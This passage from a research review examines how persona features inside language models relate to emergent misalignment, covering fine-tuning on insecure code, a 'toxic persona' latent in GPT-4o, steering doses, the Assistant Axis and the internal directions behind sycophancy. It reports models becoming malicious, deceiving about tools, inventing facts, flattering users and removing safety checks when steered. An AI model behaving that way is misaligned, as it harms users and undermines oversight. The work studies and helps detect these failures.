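The average overlap between subjects was 0.513, which is 657 times the 4/5,120 (about 0.00078) expected for two random four-dimensional subspaces. The least similar pair, medicine and code, still overlapped by 0.479. Code matters here because emergent misalignment was first found on that subject.

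The overlap of 657 times the baseline shows that the four subjects share some structure, but not that the structure is specific to personas. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to everything, so almost any contrast that recurs across subjects will exceed the random baseline. Nadaf also built subspaces for writing style, using contrasts such as formal against casual, and for topic. The style subspaces overlapped each other by 0.801 and the topic subspaces by 0.455. By the same calculation, these are about 1,025 and 580 times the baseline, which puts persona between them.

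The style subspaces overlap one another more than the persona subspaces do, so the persona subspaces might just capture style, since a reckless writer may simply sound different. To check, Nadaf merged the four subspaces of each kind into an eight-dimensional shared core and measured how much of the persona core lay inside the style core. The share was 0.182, and the share inside the topic core was about 0.10. Nadaf had decided in advance to treat persona as a separate object only if these shares were below 0.30. The style subspaces overlap more because formal prose looks much the same in medicine and in code, whereas reckless advice about drugs has less in common with reckless advice about passwords.

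The separation is incomplete. The overlap of 0.182 is more than a hundred times what random cores would give, so some of the persona core is style. The test also covers only the twelve style contrasts that Nadaf wrote, and a different set, such as one built around swagger or carelessness, might capture more of the core.

### How fine-tuning moves the activations

Finding a shared core in an ordinary model doesn't show whether fine-tuning uses it. Nadaf took three versions of Qwen2.5-14B that another team had fine-tuned separately, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and measured how each one's activations had shifted from the original's. Nadaf then subtracted a common component and scored how nearly the three remaining shifts shared one direction. The score was 0.90, and it stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 across 24 layers. Random weight changes of the same form,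 put through the same processing, scored 0.11. This control is much better than a random subspace because it includes the agreement that the processing itself creates.

But all three datasets consist of careless advice, and one team made all three models. Convergence between a model trained on bad medical advice and one trained on insecure code would be stronger evidence of a general character variable.

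Fine-tuning may cause such a shift by eroding the post-training that made the model well behaved, returning it toward its pre-trained state, or by pushing the model toward a particular character. Drake and Eberstadt measured both movements in Qwen2.5 models. LoRA training on insecure code moved the activations about eight units along a misalignment-persona direction, consistently across five runs, while LoRA training on secure code moved them less than half a unit. Broad misalignment accompanied this movement, not a drift back toward the pre-trained model. Full fine-tuning on the same insecure code moved the activations away from the persona direction, which is consistent with the little misalignment it produced.

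Nadaf's measurement of the first training step, where insecure code had only a 7% edge over the teaching version, adds less. The more that step pushed the model toward misaligned answers on a group of questions, the further later training tended to move it on that group, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 up to step 375. But this mostly reflected which questions are easy to move with any training, including the teaching version. The total weight changes of the three finished misaligned models pointed toward misaligned answers five to seven times less than the first step did. So the first step represents the whole process poorly, and Nadaf did not measure what happens in between. The measurement also compares weight changes with answer probabilities and does not involve the persona core.

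Nadaf's results come from a single-author preprint on one model, and all the fine-tuning used LoRA. The model had already been post-trained, and the persona core overlaps the direction that marks the default Assistant (mean cosine similarity of 0.565 over three layers), so post-training could have created or sharpened the core. Settling this would require extracting the core again from the pre-trained version, which Nadaf did not do.

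### Comparing SAE latents before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues started from a misaligned model, not from a named trait, and asked which of its components had changed. They trained their SAE on some of GPT-4o's own pre-training text and then proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on the 44 evaluation prompts and recorded the average strength of each of the 2.1 million latents.
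2. They ranked the latents by how much their strength had risen, averaging over nine misaligned models.
3. They took the 1,000 latents that rose most, steered GPT-4o with each one, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while the answers stayed coherent.
4. They interpreted those ten by reading the passages of web text and chat on which each was strongest.

A latent's number is its place in the ranking, so latent #10 rose tenth most. Seven of the ten have a fairly clear interpretation:

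| Latent | Label | Text on which it is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters, and jailbreak prompts that give the model a persona |
| #89 | sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice |
| #31 | sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech |
| #55 | sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic lines from fictional characters |
| #340 | "what not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
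| #249 | understatement | Stories that play down what happens in them |
| #269 | scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and experiences |

The other three respond to conflict in fan fiction, to miscellaneous narration, and to reflective first-person prose.

Almost all of these labels describe a voice. The latents stay active over long stretches of a document, and the words on which they peak often have no obvious connection with the label. Such a latent is a reasonable candidate for a character variable, since a character also persists from sentence to sentence. The prominence of sarcasm also makes sense, because in ordinary text someone who writes out terrible car maintenance advice is often joking.

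The mixture of latents depended on the training data. Obviously wrong advice raised the sarcasm latents #31 and #55, while subtly wrong advice raised the understatement latent. Insecure code produced the most distinctive mixture. The toxic persona latent rose in every misaligned model, and the size of the rise distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one. It also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the behavioral misalignment score was still 0%.

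In one respect the procedure was easier than a real investigation would be, because Wang and colleagues already knew which misbehavior to look for and had prompts that elicited it. When they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents still ranked among the top 100, and someone reading through those 100 might have noticed them. The researchers did not test whether they could also confirm a latent's effect without prompts that elicit the misbehavior.

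Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four smaller open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and a second copy on good advice about the same subject. Comparing these two copies, rather than the misaligned model and its original, removes changes that come only from training on the subject. In all four models, the bad advice strengthened latents for jailbreak requests, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened latents for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the Assistant's identity.

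The resemblance to GPT-4o is encouraging, but Vetter and colleagues chose these categories by reading labels that are mostly machine-written summaries. They inspected the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most. The majority had no apparent connection with alignment and tracked things like conversation structure or particular tokens.

### Why a feature that changes need not be a cause

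A latent can change a great deal during fine-tuning and have nothing to do with the misbehavior. In GPT-4o, nine latents rose more than the toxic persona latent, but none of them made the final ten. In the open models, the size of a latent's rise did not predict whether steering with it caused misalignment. Vetter and colleagues picked 126 latents with suggestive labels, and steering with 25 of them caused misalignment, compared with almost none of the latents they drew at random from the same pool of strongly changed ones.

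A feature can be active during a behavior without causing it. It may be a result of the behavior. If a model insults the user, a latent for crude language will be active on the insult, but deleting that latent might leave the hostility intact. Methods that average activations over the model's own answers are especially likely to pick up such features. A feature may also be a by-product of training, as when training on medical answers strengthens a latent for bulleted lists. Or it may accompany the cause, which lies along another direction.

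Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, propose a way of ranking latents that takes account of this. For a given answer, they estimate how much less likely the answer would become if a latent returned to its usual level. Let a be the activation at a token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the latent's direction. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss on the answer, which lists how fast the loss changes as each entry of a changes. Their estimate is

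δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

A latent's score depends on how much the answer depends on the latent and how far the latent's activation is above its usual level. Both must be large for the score to be high.

In an invented example, latent A is 8 units above its usual level, but the answer barely depends on it (g·d = −0.01), so δ = 0.08. Latent B is only 0.5 units above its usual level, but the answer depends on it much more (g·d = −2), so δ = 1. Resetting A would make the answer about 8% less likely, while resetting B would make it about 2.7 times less likely. Ranking by activation puts A first, and ranking by attribution puts B first.

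Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They took 35 prompts that sometimes led to misaligned answers and sometimes to good ones, computed δ for both kinds of answer, and ranked the latents by the difference. When they steered with each of the top 100 latents, more of them changed the misalignment rate than in the top 100 ranked by activation, and the average change was larger. The method also requires only one model, so it could be used where there is no well-behaved version to compare against. But δ relies on the loss changing linearly with the latent, which is only roughly true, so the latents it selects still need to be tested by intervening on them.

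Nadaf acknowledges that the same caution applies to the shared core, since a subspace could be common to four subjects and distinct from style without affecting the model's behavior.

### Where persona features come from

According to the persona selection model, persona features come from pre-training. If so, they should activate most strongly on recognizable kinds of pre-training text and be present before any post-training.

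The four models' training data is not public, so Vetter and colleagues used one million web documents from an open corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 latents that had caused misalignment under steering, they ranked the documents by the latent's average strength. Some of the top documents were about dark fictional characters, often from fan sites. Others involved domination and coercion, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who described their violence as self-defense. Latents for sarcasm were strongest on mocking, cynical writing about almost anything, much of it blogs and opinion pieces. So a feature that makes a model malicious may come from a tone that is common on the web, and a filter that removed only openly harmful documents would miss much of the writing with that tone.

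This evidence is correlational. A document that strongly activates a latent may not have helped create it, and nobody knows whether these particular documents were in the models' training data. Vetter and colleagues did test whether the documents could strengthen the latents by fine-tuning each model on the top 1,000 documents for one latent at a time. The latent became stronger in 21 of 23 cases.

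But fine-tuning on these documents caused little misalignment. For three of the latents, Vetter and colleagues turned the human-written documents into answers to matching questions, cleaning up the text while keeping its content and tone. The highest rate of misaligned responses from any model fine-tuned on these answers was 4.58%, and 32% of that model's responses were incoherent. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers, using the documents only as inspiration. Gemma 3 fine-tuned on these gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time, and less than 10% of its answers were incoherent. With the same training settings but pairs inspired by random documents, the rate of misaligned answers was 3.96%, so the documents' content and form both affected misalignment.

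Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the Assistant. This would explain why the human-written text failed, since a fan page about a villain describes someone else, while a villainous reply to a user is evidence about the Assistant. The experiment can't rule out that models simply learn more readily from text written by other models.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when persona vectors emerge during pre-training. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during pre-training, and extracted vectors from 17 of them. Because a pre-trained model doesn't reliably follow instructions such as "be evil", they described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm and had the model continue the text. They could extract vectors once the model had seen about 0.22% of its pre-training text. Earlier copies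 either could not write coherently or could not show the trait, so the directions may have existed before they could be extracted.

Evil reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens of pre-training, while humor had barely appeared by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, but they could still steer the finished chat model. The similarity rose steadily as pre-training continued. Post-training mainly weakened the traits. For evil and sycophancy, this happened when the developers trained the model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, not during the earlier stage of imitating good answers.

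A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results with one exception. Vectors for evil extracted before about 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on the finished chat model. Whether an early direction persists may therefore vary by model and by trait.

Together these results make it likely that directions such as evil and sycophancy originate in pre-training. Marks and colleagues add that SAEs trained on a pre-trained model usually still work on its post-trained version, which would be odd if post-training had built new representations from scratch. The origin of Nadaf's core is less certain, because nobody has looked for it in a pre-trained Qwen model.

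### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* maps characters in general, rather than starting from a bad trait, and locates the Assistant among them. The study covers Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A language model wrote 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive, with five instructions for eliciting each. Each of the three models answered 240 questions in every role under each instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge discarded the answers in which the model had not taken on the role, and averaging the activations over the rest gave a vector for each role.

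The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The leading component was almost the same in all three models. Roles like bard, ghost and leviathan were at one end, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at the other. The default Assistant, which the researchers had not used to compute the components, was almost at the consultant end. On the other components it was somewhere in the middle.

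They define the Assistant Axis as a difference of averages:

axis = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of the fully played roles)

This uses the contrast method with the full set of characters in place of the opposite trait. At each model's middle layer, the axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading component.

A version of the axis exists before post-training. When the pre-trained version of Gemma 2 27B processed answers written by the chat version, its components were nearly identical to the chat version's. The researchers used the axis from chat models to steer the pre-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed sentences like "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant end made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious or spiritual purpose less often. The axis therefore seems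 to separate helpful professionals from other people before post-training, and to become associated with being an AI later.

A model's position on the axis also changes during a conversation. In simulated chats, the models stayed near the Assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, and moved away from it when the user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. The position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on the model's previous position.

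When Qwen 3 32B played a role and then received a harmful request, it complied more often the further the role was from the Assistant, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5. But the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, and the model complied more often as the demon, so distance does not measure malice. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its default character, and something else must determine which character it has become.

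### How many dimensions the variable has

The selector formula assumed that the character variable c has perhaps one to ten dimensions. The evidence supports that range for misaligned characters but probably not for characters in general.

*The Assistant Axis* reports that 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The count also depends on which roles are included, and averaging 1,200 answers per role removes detail. Even so, most of the variation among a few hundred roles fits into far fewer dimensions than the thousands available. On ordinary chat, the whole persona space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, so much of the rest could reflect subject matter and wording.

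Estimates of the number of dimensions are smaller for the narrower question of how models go bad. Nadaf's three models moved in nearly one direction. Nadaf chose four dimensions for each subject's persona subspace, but most of the variation in each fell along about two. This is partly a result of the method, since the reckless and careful writers were meant to differ in only one way, and the style subspaces were about as compact.

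The best evidence that one direction is too few comes from GPT-4o. Its ten latents were more similar to one another than random latents are, but not identical, and different datasets raised different ones. If bad advice always moved the model toward a single villainous persona, obviously wrong and subtly wrong advice should have raised the same latents in the same proportions. A handful of related directions fits the evidence better, though a single direction is a good approximation when the training data is all of one kind. Deleting the toxic persona direction could therefore leave a model that no longer sounds like a villain but still plays down the dangers of whatever it recommends.

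## Inducing behavior by adding a persona direction

Researchers find candidate persona directions by reading activations, looking for directions that grow stronger in misaligned models, for example, or that separate one kind of writer from another. To test whether a candidate affects behavior, they add it to the activations of a well-behaved model and look at what the model writes. They also need a control, usually a random vector of the same length, because adding a large enough vector in any direction changes a model's answers.

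### Steering with persona vectors

A persona vector is the average activation of the character with the trait minus that of the opposite character, so adding it once (α = 1) moves the opposite character's average to that of the character with the trait. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the model returns to its usual behavior as soon as researchers stop adding the vector.

Researchers use the same method for hallucination, which means confidently inventing facts, by contrasting answers that make up a citation with answers that admit ignorance. The choice of contrasting answers affects what happens when the direction is subtracted. If the non-sycophantic answers came from an instruction to disagree with the user, subtracting a large multiple of the sycophancy direction may make the model contrarian instead of honest.

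Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the procedure for evil, sycophancy, and other traits, and could steer a finished chat model even with vectors from early in its pre-training. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Soligo and colleagues computed a persona vector for general misalignment. Adding the vector to an aligned model made it misaligned. The same method also gave separate vectors for specific kinds of misbehavior. The most detailed dose and control measurements are for malice, so much less can be concluded from them about flattery or invented facts.

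### The toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent. Adding the latent's direction to ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and its answers read like those of a comically evil character. Subtracting the direction suppressed misalignment in versions of GPT-4o that fine-tuning had already misaligned. The subtraction test needs a misaligned model because ordinary GPT-4o has almost no misalignment to remove.

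The researchers set each latent's steering strength using the same limit on incoherent answers, so their ranking compares how much misalignment each latent can cause before the text becomes incoherent. The toxic persona latent ranked first. The other candidates serve as a partial control, because all 1,000 latents screened had grown stronger after bad training and all were steered, yet only a small minority had a strong effect.

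A single misalignment score hides differences between the latents, so Wang and colleagues also tested the steered models on a wider set of prompts covering several kinds of misbehavior. The toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors. The latent for sarcasm and satire (#31) did increase factual errors, and the latent for sarcasm in fiction (#55) was the most effective at producing absurd or satirical answers. None of the steered models had the same profile of misbehavior as any fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning must do more than turn up one of these ten latents.

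Three further tests concern deception and related behavior:

- **Tool deception.** The model gets questions that it could answer only with tools it doesn't have, and the test counts confident answers.
- **Sabotage of oversight.** The model has to improve a system's efficiency, and could do so by removing safety checks.
- **Invented facts.** The model gets questions about events after its training data ends.

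Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent raised its scores on sabotage and invented facts but not on tool deception, which means bluffing about missing tools. A different latent, which activates most strongly on conversations where one character lies to another, raised all three scores. The toxic persona and tool deception are therefore at least partly separate in GPT-4o.

### The assistant persona latent

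The search for the toxic persona latent covered only latents that bad training had strengthened. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), uses the same SAE on GPT-4o to examine the 1,000 latents that bad training had weakened most. It numbers them from the bottom, so latent #-1 is the one that weakened most. To restore a weakened latent, the experiment adds its direction at every token with a strength of 0.4 times the median activation length.

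Several of these latents realigned misaligned models. Of the ten most effective, seven activate on answers in question-and-answer text or on explanations and advice, the kinds of text ChatGPT normally writes. The other three activate on grief-filled notices, quotations in official announcements, and formal legal or financial documents.

Raising latent #-1 had the largest effect, reducing both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Every other latent that improved alignment made the answers less coherent. Since raising latent #-1 kept the answers coherent, damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the drop in misalignment.

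Several observations connect latent #-1 to the Assistant. On web text, it activates most strongly on instructional and consumer explanations. In chats, it peaks at the end of the marker that opens every Assistant reply, where no other latent is stronger. It is also slightly active on the word "ChatGPT" in the opening instructions and on "you" in a user's message. When GPT-4o answered the same questions once as the Assistant and once as a user, the latent ranked ninth among the latents that were more active in the Assistant's answers.

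Raising latent #-1 may improve alignment largely by changing the style of the answers. When GPT-5 compared the two sets of answers, it described those with the latent raised as "clear, neutral, practical advice". Such answers will rarely score as malicious. The experiment does not establish whether the model has lost any of its malicious tendencies or only answers in a style in which they don't show.

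Lowering many of the Assistant latents that best repaired misaligned models caused little misalignment in ordinary GPT-4o. The toxic persona latent worked in both directions, causing misalignment when raised in GPT-4o and reducing it when lowered in misaligned models. These results suggest that character does not vary along a single scale from helpful Assistant to villain. OpenAI infers that misaligned persona features drive misalignment and that Assistant features protect against it.

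The asymmetry alone is weaker evidence for two roles than it looks, because two features that act on a single scale can also produce it. In an invented example, a model misbehaves when its score is above 0. The healthy model scores −3 and the misaligned one +1. Changing an Assistant feature can move the score by 2 in either direction, and changing the toxic persona feature can move it by 4. The Assistant feature can then correct the misaligned model but can't make the healthy one misbehave, while the toxic persona feature can do both.

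| Change | Healthy model (starts at −3) | Misaligned model (starts at +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the toxic persona feature | +1, misbehaves | |
| Lower the toxic persona feature | | −3, behaves |
| Lower an Assistant feature | −1, still behaves | |
| Raise an Assistant feature | | −1, behaves |

The single-scale account reproduces the whole pattern because the healthy model starts further from the threshold for misbehavior. Lowering the Assistant features by increasing amounts would help tell the accounts apart, since a large enough reduction would cause misbehavior if there is a single scale.

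The model's behavior without the Assistant feature is better evidence. GPT-5 described the answers with latent #-1 lowered as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", which doesn't suggest a villain. The description better fits the far end of the axis in *The Assistant Axis*, where the bard and the ghost are. Moving away from the Assistant thus appears to be different from moving toward malice. If so, the character variable c in the selector formula would need at least two dimensions, and bad training would change both. OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona also suppresses the default one, but it tested only misaligned personas.

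### A dose series on an untouched model

The latents in GPT-4o came from comparing a normal model with a misaligned one, so they might only describe what fine-tuning did and have no equivalent in a model without it. Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting the direction from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without fine-tuning it, and saving the direction before training any of the misaligned models used for comparison.

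To test whether the contrast between reckless and careful descriptions of the writer also affects what the model writes, Nadaf added its leading direction at layers 18, 24 and 30 for every token:

h → h + α·s·d

Here d has length one, and s is the median length of an activation at that layer on neutral prompts. A dose of 0.3 therefore adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation at the layer where it is applied. A judge model scored 700 answers at each dose. The control was a random vector of the same length, added at the same layers.

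| Dose α | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers | Average alignment score | Misaligned answers, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 94.0 | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 90.9 | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 79.9 | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 61.5 | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 38.8 | 0.0% |

The misalignment rate seems to jump at a steering strength of about 0.2, but this is partly an effect of the cutoff, which counts an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30. The average score was already falling at 0.15. Adding more of the direction makes answers gradually worse, so more of them fall below the cutoff.

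At the highest dose in the table, the model without fine-tuning was more misaligned than a fine-tuned copy, which gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. It was worse on seven of the eight standard questions, by an average of 36 percentage points. Nadaf averaged within each group of related questions before averaging across groups, and left out answers on subjects close to the fine-tuning data, which gave a top figure of 45.4%. Averaging over all individual answers and including those subjects raises it to 58.3%. This second method gives much more weight to the eight standard questions, which have 50 answers each, while the rest have four. Misalignment rises with the dose under both methods.

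The random vector is a weaker control than its row of zeros makes it seem. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.014 (1/√5120) with any particular direction, so a random push of 30% moves an activation by only about 0.4% of its length along any one direction that the later layers use. The control shows that not every push of that size makes the model malicious. It is a single random draw, though, and other meaningful directions could also make the model malicious.

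A less interesting explanation for the effect is also possible. The reckless description presented a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance, so the direction may work like a hidden instruction to write that way. That would still fit the idea of a selector, because the model would be using one variable both to recognize a reckless writer and to write as one. But insecure code is very different from an explicit description of recklessness, and the dose series alone doesn't show that fine-tuning uses the same variable. Nadaf investigated that separately by blocking the direction during fine-tuning.

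### Transplanting a direction between models

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a persona direction works outside the model it came from. They extracted the direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only pre-training with the first. The second model had not been through the first's fine-tuning, so any misbehavior must come from the direction and from what the second model already contained.

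The study used two models partly for a practical reason. A base model, which has been pre-trained but not post-trained, contains a readable persona direction, but steering along it mostly makes the model's text incoherent. A model trained to follow instructions can respond coherently to the same steering. Drake and Eberstadt call this a gap between representation and expression, and propose the transplant as a general way to test directions in models that can't act on them.

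Their main run used one version of the direction at a dose chosen from a trial series:

| Vector added to the recipient | Answers | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Persona direction | 2,000 | 3.55% |
| Random direction | 2,000 | 0.90% |
| Sentiment direction | 800 | 0.38% |
| None | 2,000 | 0.55% |

The sentiment direction has the same length as the persona direction and represents something real, so it partly answers the objection to random controls. Adding it changed the sentiment of the model's outputs but did not make the model malicious.

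Adding directions from three separately fine-tuned models produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, or roughly 23 versus 9 of the 800 answers per model. A fourth fine-tuned model gave too few misaligned answers to define a direction. The effect appeared on all eight evaluation questions, and every misaligned answer was prose, not code.

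These rates are low, but they roughly match the effect of the original training. LoRA training on insecure code gave 3.4% in the post-trained Qwen2.5-32B and 1.8% in the base model. It remains unclear whether a direction can also transfer the much stronger misalignment caused by openly bad advice. The one attempt that Drake and Eberstadt report was less successful. They took a direction from a model trained on bad medical advice and added it to a base model, but the result was clearly above the controls only at the highest dose.

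### Loss of coherence at high doses

In Nadaf's series, the text became incoherent between doses of 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.5 only 4.7% of answers were still coherent, and at 0.75 none were. This is probably because the later layers learned to process activations produced by real text, and a strong push creates activations that real text never does. If an activation is at right angles to the added direction, a dose of 0.3 turns it by about 17 degrees and a dose of 0.5 by about 27. The total displacement can be larger with pushes at three layers.

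The random vector damaged the text much less. At 0.5, 87% of answers were still coherent, though at 0.75 none were, as with the persona direction. The persona direction therefore breaks the text at a lower strength than its length alone would explain, presumably because later layers respond to it more strongly.

Incoherence also distorts the misalignment rate, because an answer must be coherent to count as misaligned. At a dose of 0.5, the rate over all answers falls to about 5%, which could look like a recovery but reflects how few answers are coherent. Among the coherent answers, the rate is 87%, though these are a small and unusual subset. Nadaf had decided before the experiment to fit the trend only up to a dose of 0.3.

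The transplant had a milder version of this problem. In the main run, the misalignment rate was 3.55% of all answers but 4.92% of coherent ones, which implies that about 28% of the answers were incoherent. In a second transplant, the rates were 3.35% and 5.24%, which implies about 36%. Drake and Eberstadt's controls stayed at or below 1.1% on both measures, so incoherent text does not explain the difference. But the steered model was impaired enough that a user would notice.

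The effects of strong steering are also evidence against treating steering as an imitation of fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model that is misaligned and fully fluent cannot be in the same state as a steered model whose answers are nonsense a third of the time. Steering adds the same vector to every token of every prompt, while a fine-tuned model can vary its character from one token to the next.

### Other routes to the same behavior

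Adding a persona direction is enough to make a model give misaligned answers, but when a model is misaligned without this intervention, its answers may have a different cause.

In GPT-4o, steering with any one of ten latents could make the model misaligned, so none of them is the only way to produce misalignment. The latents are related and may all act through something shared in later layers, but steering alone can't show whether they do.

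Directions also vary with the training data. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from Qwen2.5 models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice. They first rescaled the activation space so that dimensions in which all activations vary a lot would not inflate every similarity. After this correction, the code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from repeated training runs on the same code data had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise between runs does not explain the low similarities across datasets. The correction lowered the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

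This seems to conflict with Nadaf's score of 0.90 for how closely the shifts in three fine-tuned models aligned. But the two measures differ, and Drake and Eberstadt defined the directions differently. The raw activations of misaligned models may shift in a similar direction while the parts that distinguish the models' characters are mostly separate. In that case, a persona direction from one kind of bad data would be a poor guide to a model corrupted by another kind.

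When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, the overall shift in its activations had a cosine similarity with the persona direction of 0.17 at rank 1 and 0.11 at rank 32. The persona direction therefore accounted for only about 3% and 1% of the shift's squared length. Adding only this direction leaves out nearly all of the shift, though the rest may be irrelevant to misalignment, since much of it also occurs after training on secure code.

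Wang and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues in which adding a steering vector at one layer reproduced most of a fine-tune's effect on a model's behavior. Whether a single vector is enough has to be checked in each case. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a smaller Qwen2.5 model's activations toward the persona direction while training it on code, the finished model was no more misaligned than one pushed in a random direction.

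## Whether sycophancy and deception share one feature

If a few internal variables set a model's whole character, the variables that control malice should also control how readily it flatters and lies to people. Researchers can test this by finding a direction for each behavior and checking whether steering along one changes the others.

### Agreement, praise and the truth

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found SAE latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. According to Marks and colleagues, each latent was strongly active on text in which humans showed its trait, and adding the latent to the activations made the Assistant show the trait too. This fits the evidence that such features come from pre-training, but it doesn't establish whether everything people call sycophancy depends on the same latent.

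*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks, answering 5 is sycophantic agreement. If the user says 6, answering 6 is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is an exaggerated compliment to the user, such as "You are brilliant", whatever the answer. The researchers used only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer, so ignorance can't explain a false agreement.

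The direction for each behavior is a difference of averages, computed from arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both, with a similarity below 0.2 at every layer.

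The researchers then steered three models along each direction and measured all three behaviors. The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged over all the layers they steered.

| Model | Direction | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
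| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

A single agreement feature can't produce this pattern, because raising it would increase agreement with true and false claims alike. The results don't establish a feature specific to sycophancy either, because two ordinary features, one for agreeing with the user and one for saying something true, would be enough to produce the same pattern.

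To see why, let a be a direction that tracks whether the answer agrees with the user, and t a direction at right angles to it that tracks whether the answer is true. Agreeing with a false claim puts the activation at a − t, and agreeing with a true claim puts it at a + t. Correcting a false claim gives −a + t, and wrongly rejecting a true one gives −a − t. If the four cases are equally common, the difference-of-averages method yields a multiple of a − t for sycophantic agreement and of a + t for genuine agreement. The cosine similarity of these two directions is

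(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

In early layers, where the model may not yet represent whether the claim is true, t is short and the similarity is close to 1. When t is as long as a, the similarity is 0. The measured similarities of 0.99 and 0.07 correspond to lengths of t that are about 7% and 93% of the length of a.

If agreement and truth are separate features, steering would also be selective. When the user's claim is false, adding a − t (agreement minus truth) pushes the model toward repeating it in two ways, because repeating it is both agreeable and untrue. When the claim is true, the two pushes oppose each other and little changes. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty as an open question, and this calculation suggests that sycophantic agreement may be a combination of two more basic features.

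The separation was weaker in more natural conversations. In a benchmark where a simulated user presses a false belief over five turns, steering Qwen3-30B toward sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier, while steering it toward genuine agreement made it give in 0.02 turns earlier. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. Praise had no comparable natural test. The researchers had added the compliments to the answers, so the praise direction may partly track the presence of a compliment rather than a wish to please.

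Earlier work had steered sycophancy as a whole with a single vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that if the sycophantic examples mix several behaviors, the difference in average activations between sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples has some component along each behavior, so adding it changes all of them at once. Success with one vector is therefore poor evidence of a single mechanism.

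### Facts and opinions

Users can also press a model to agree with an opinion, where there is no correct answer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In its conversations, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or takes a neutral position, and the user pushes back. The researchers recorded activations at the end of the assistant's next reply, when the model had either given in or held its position.

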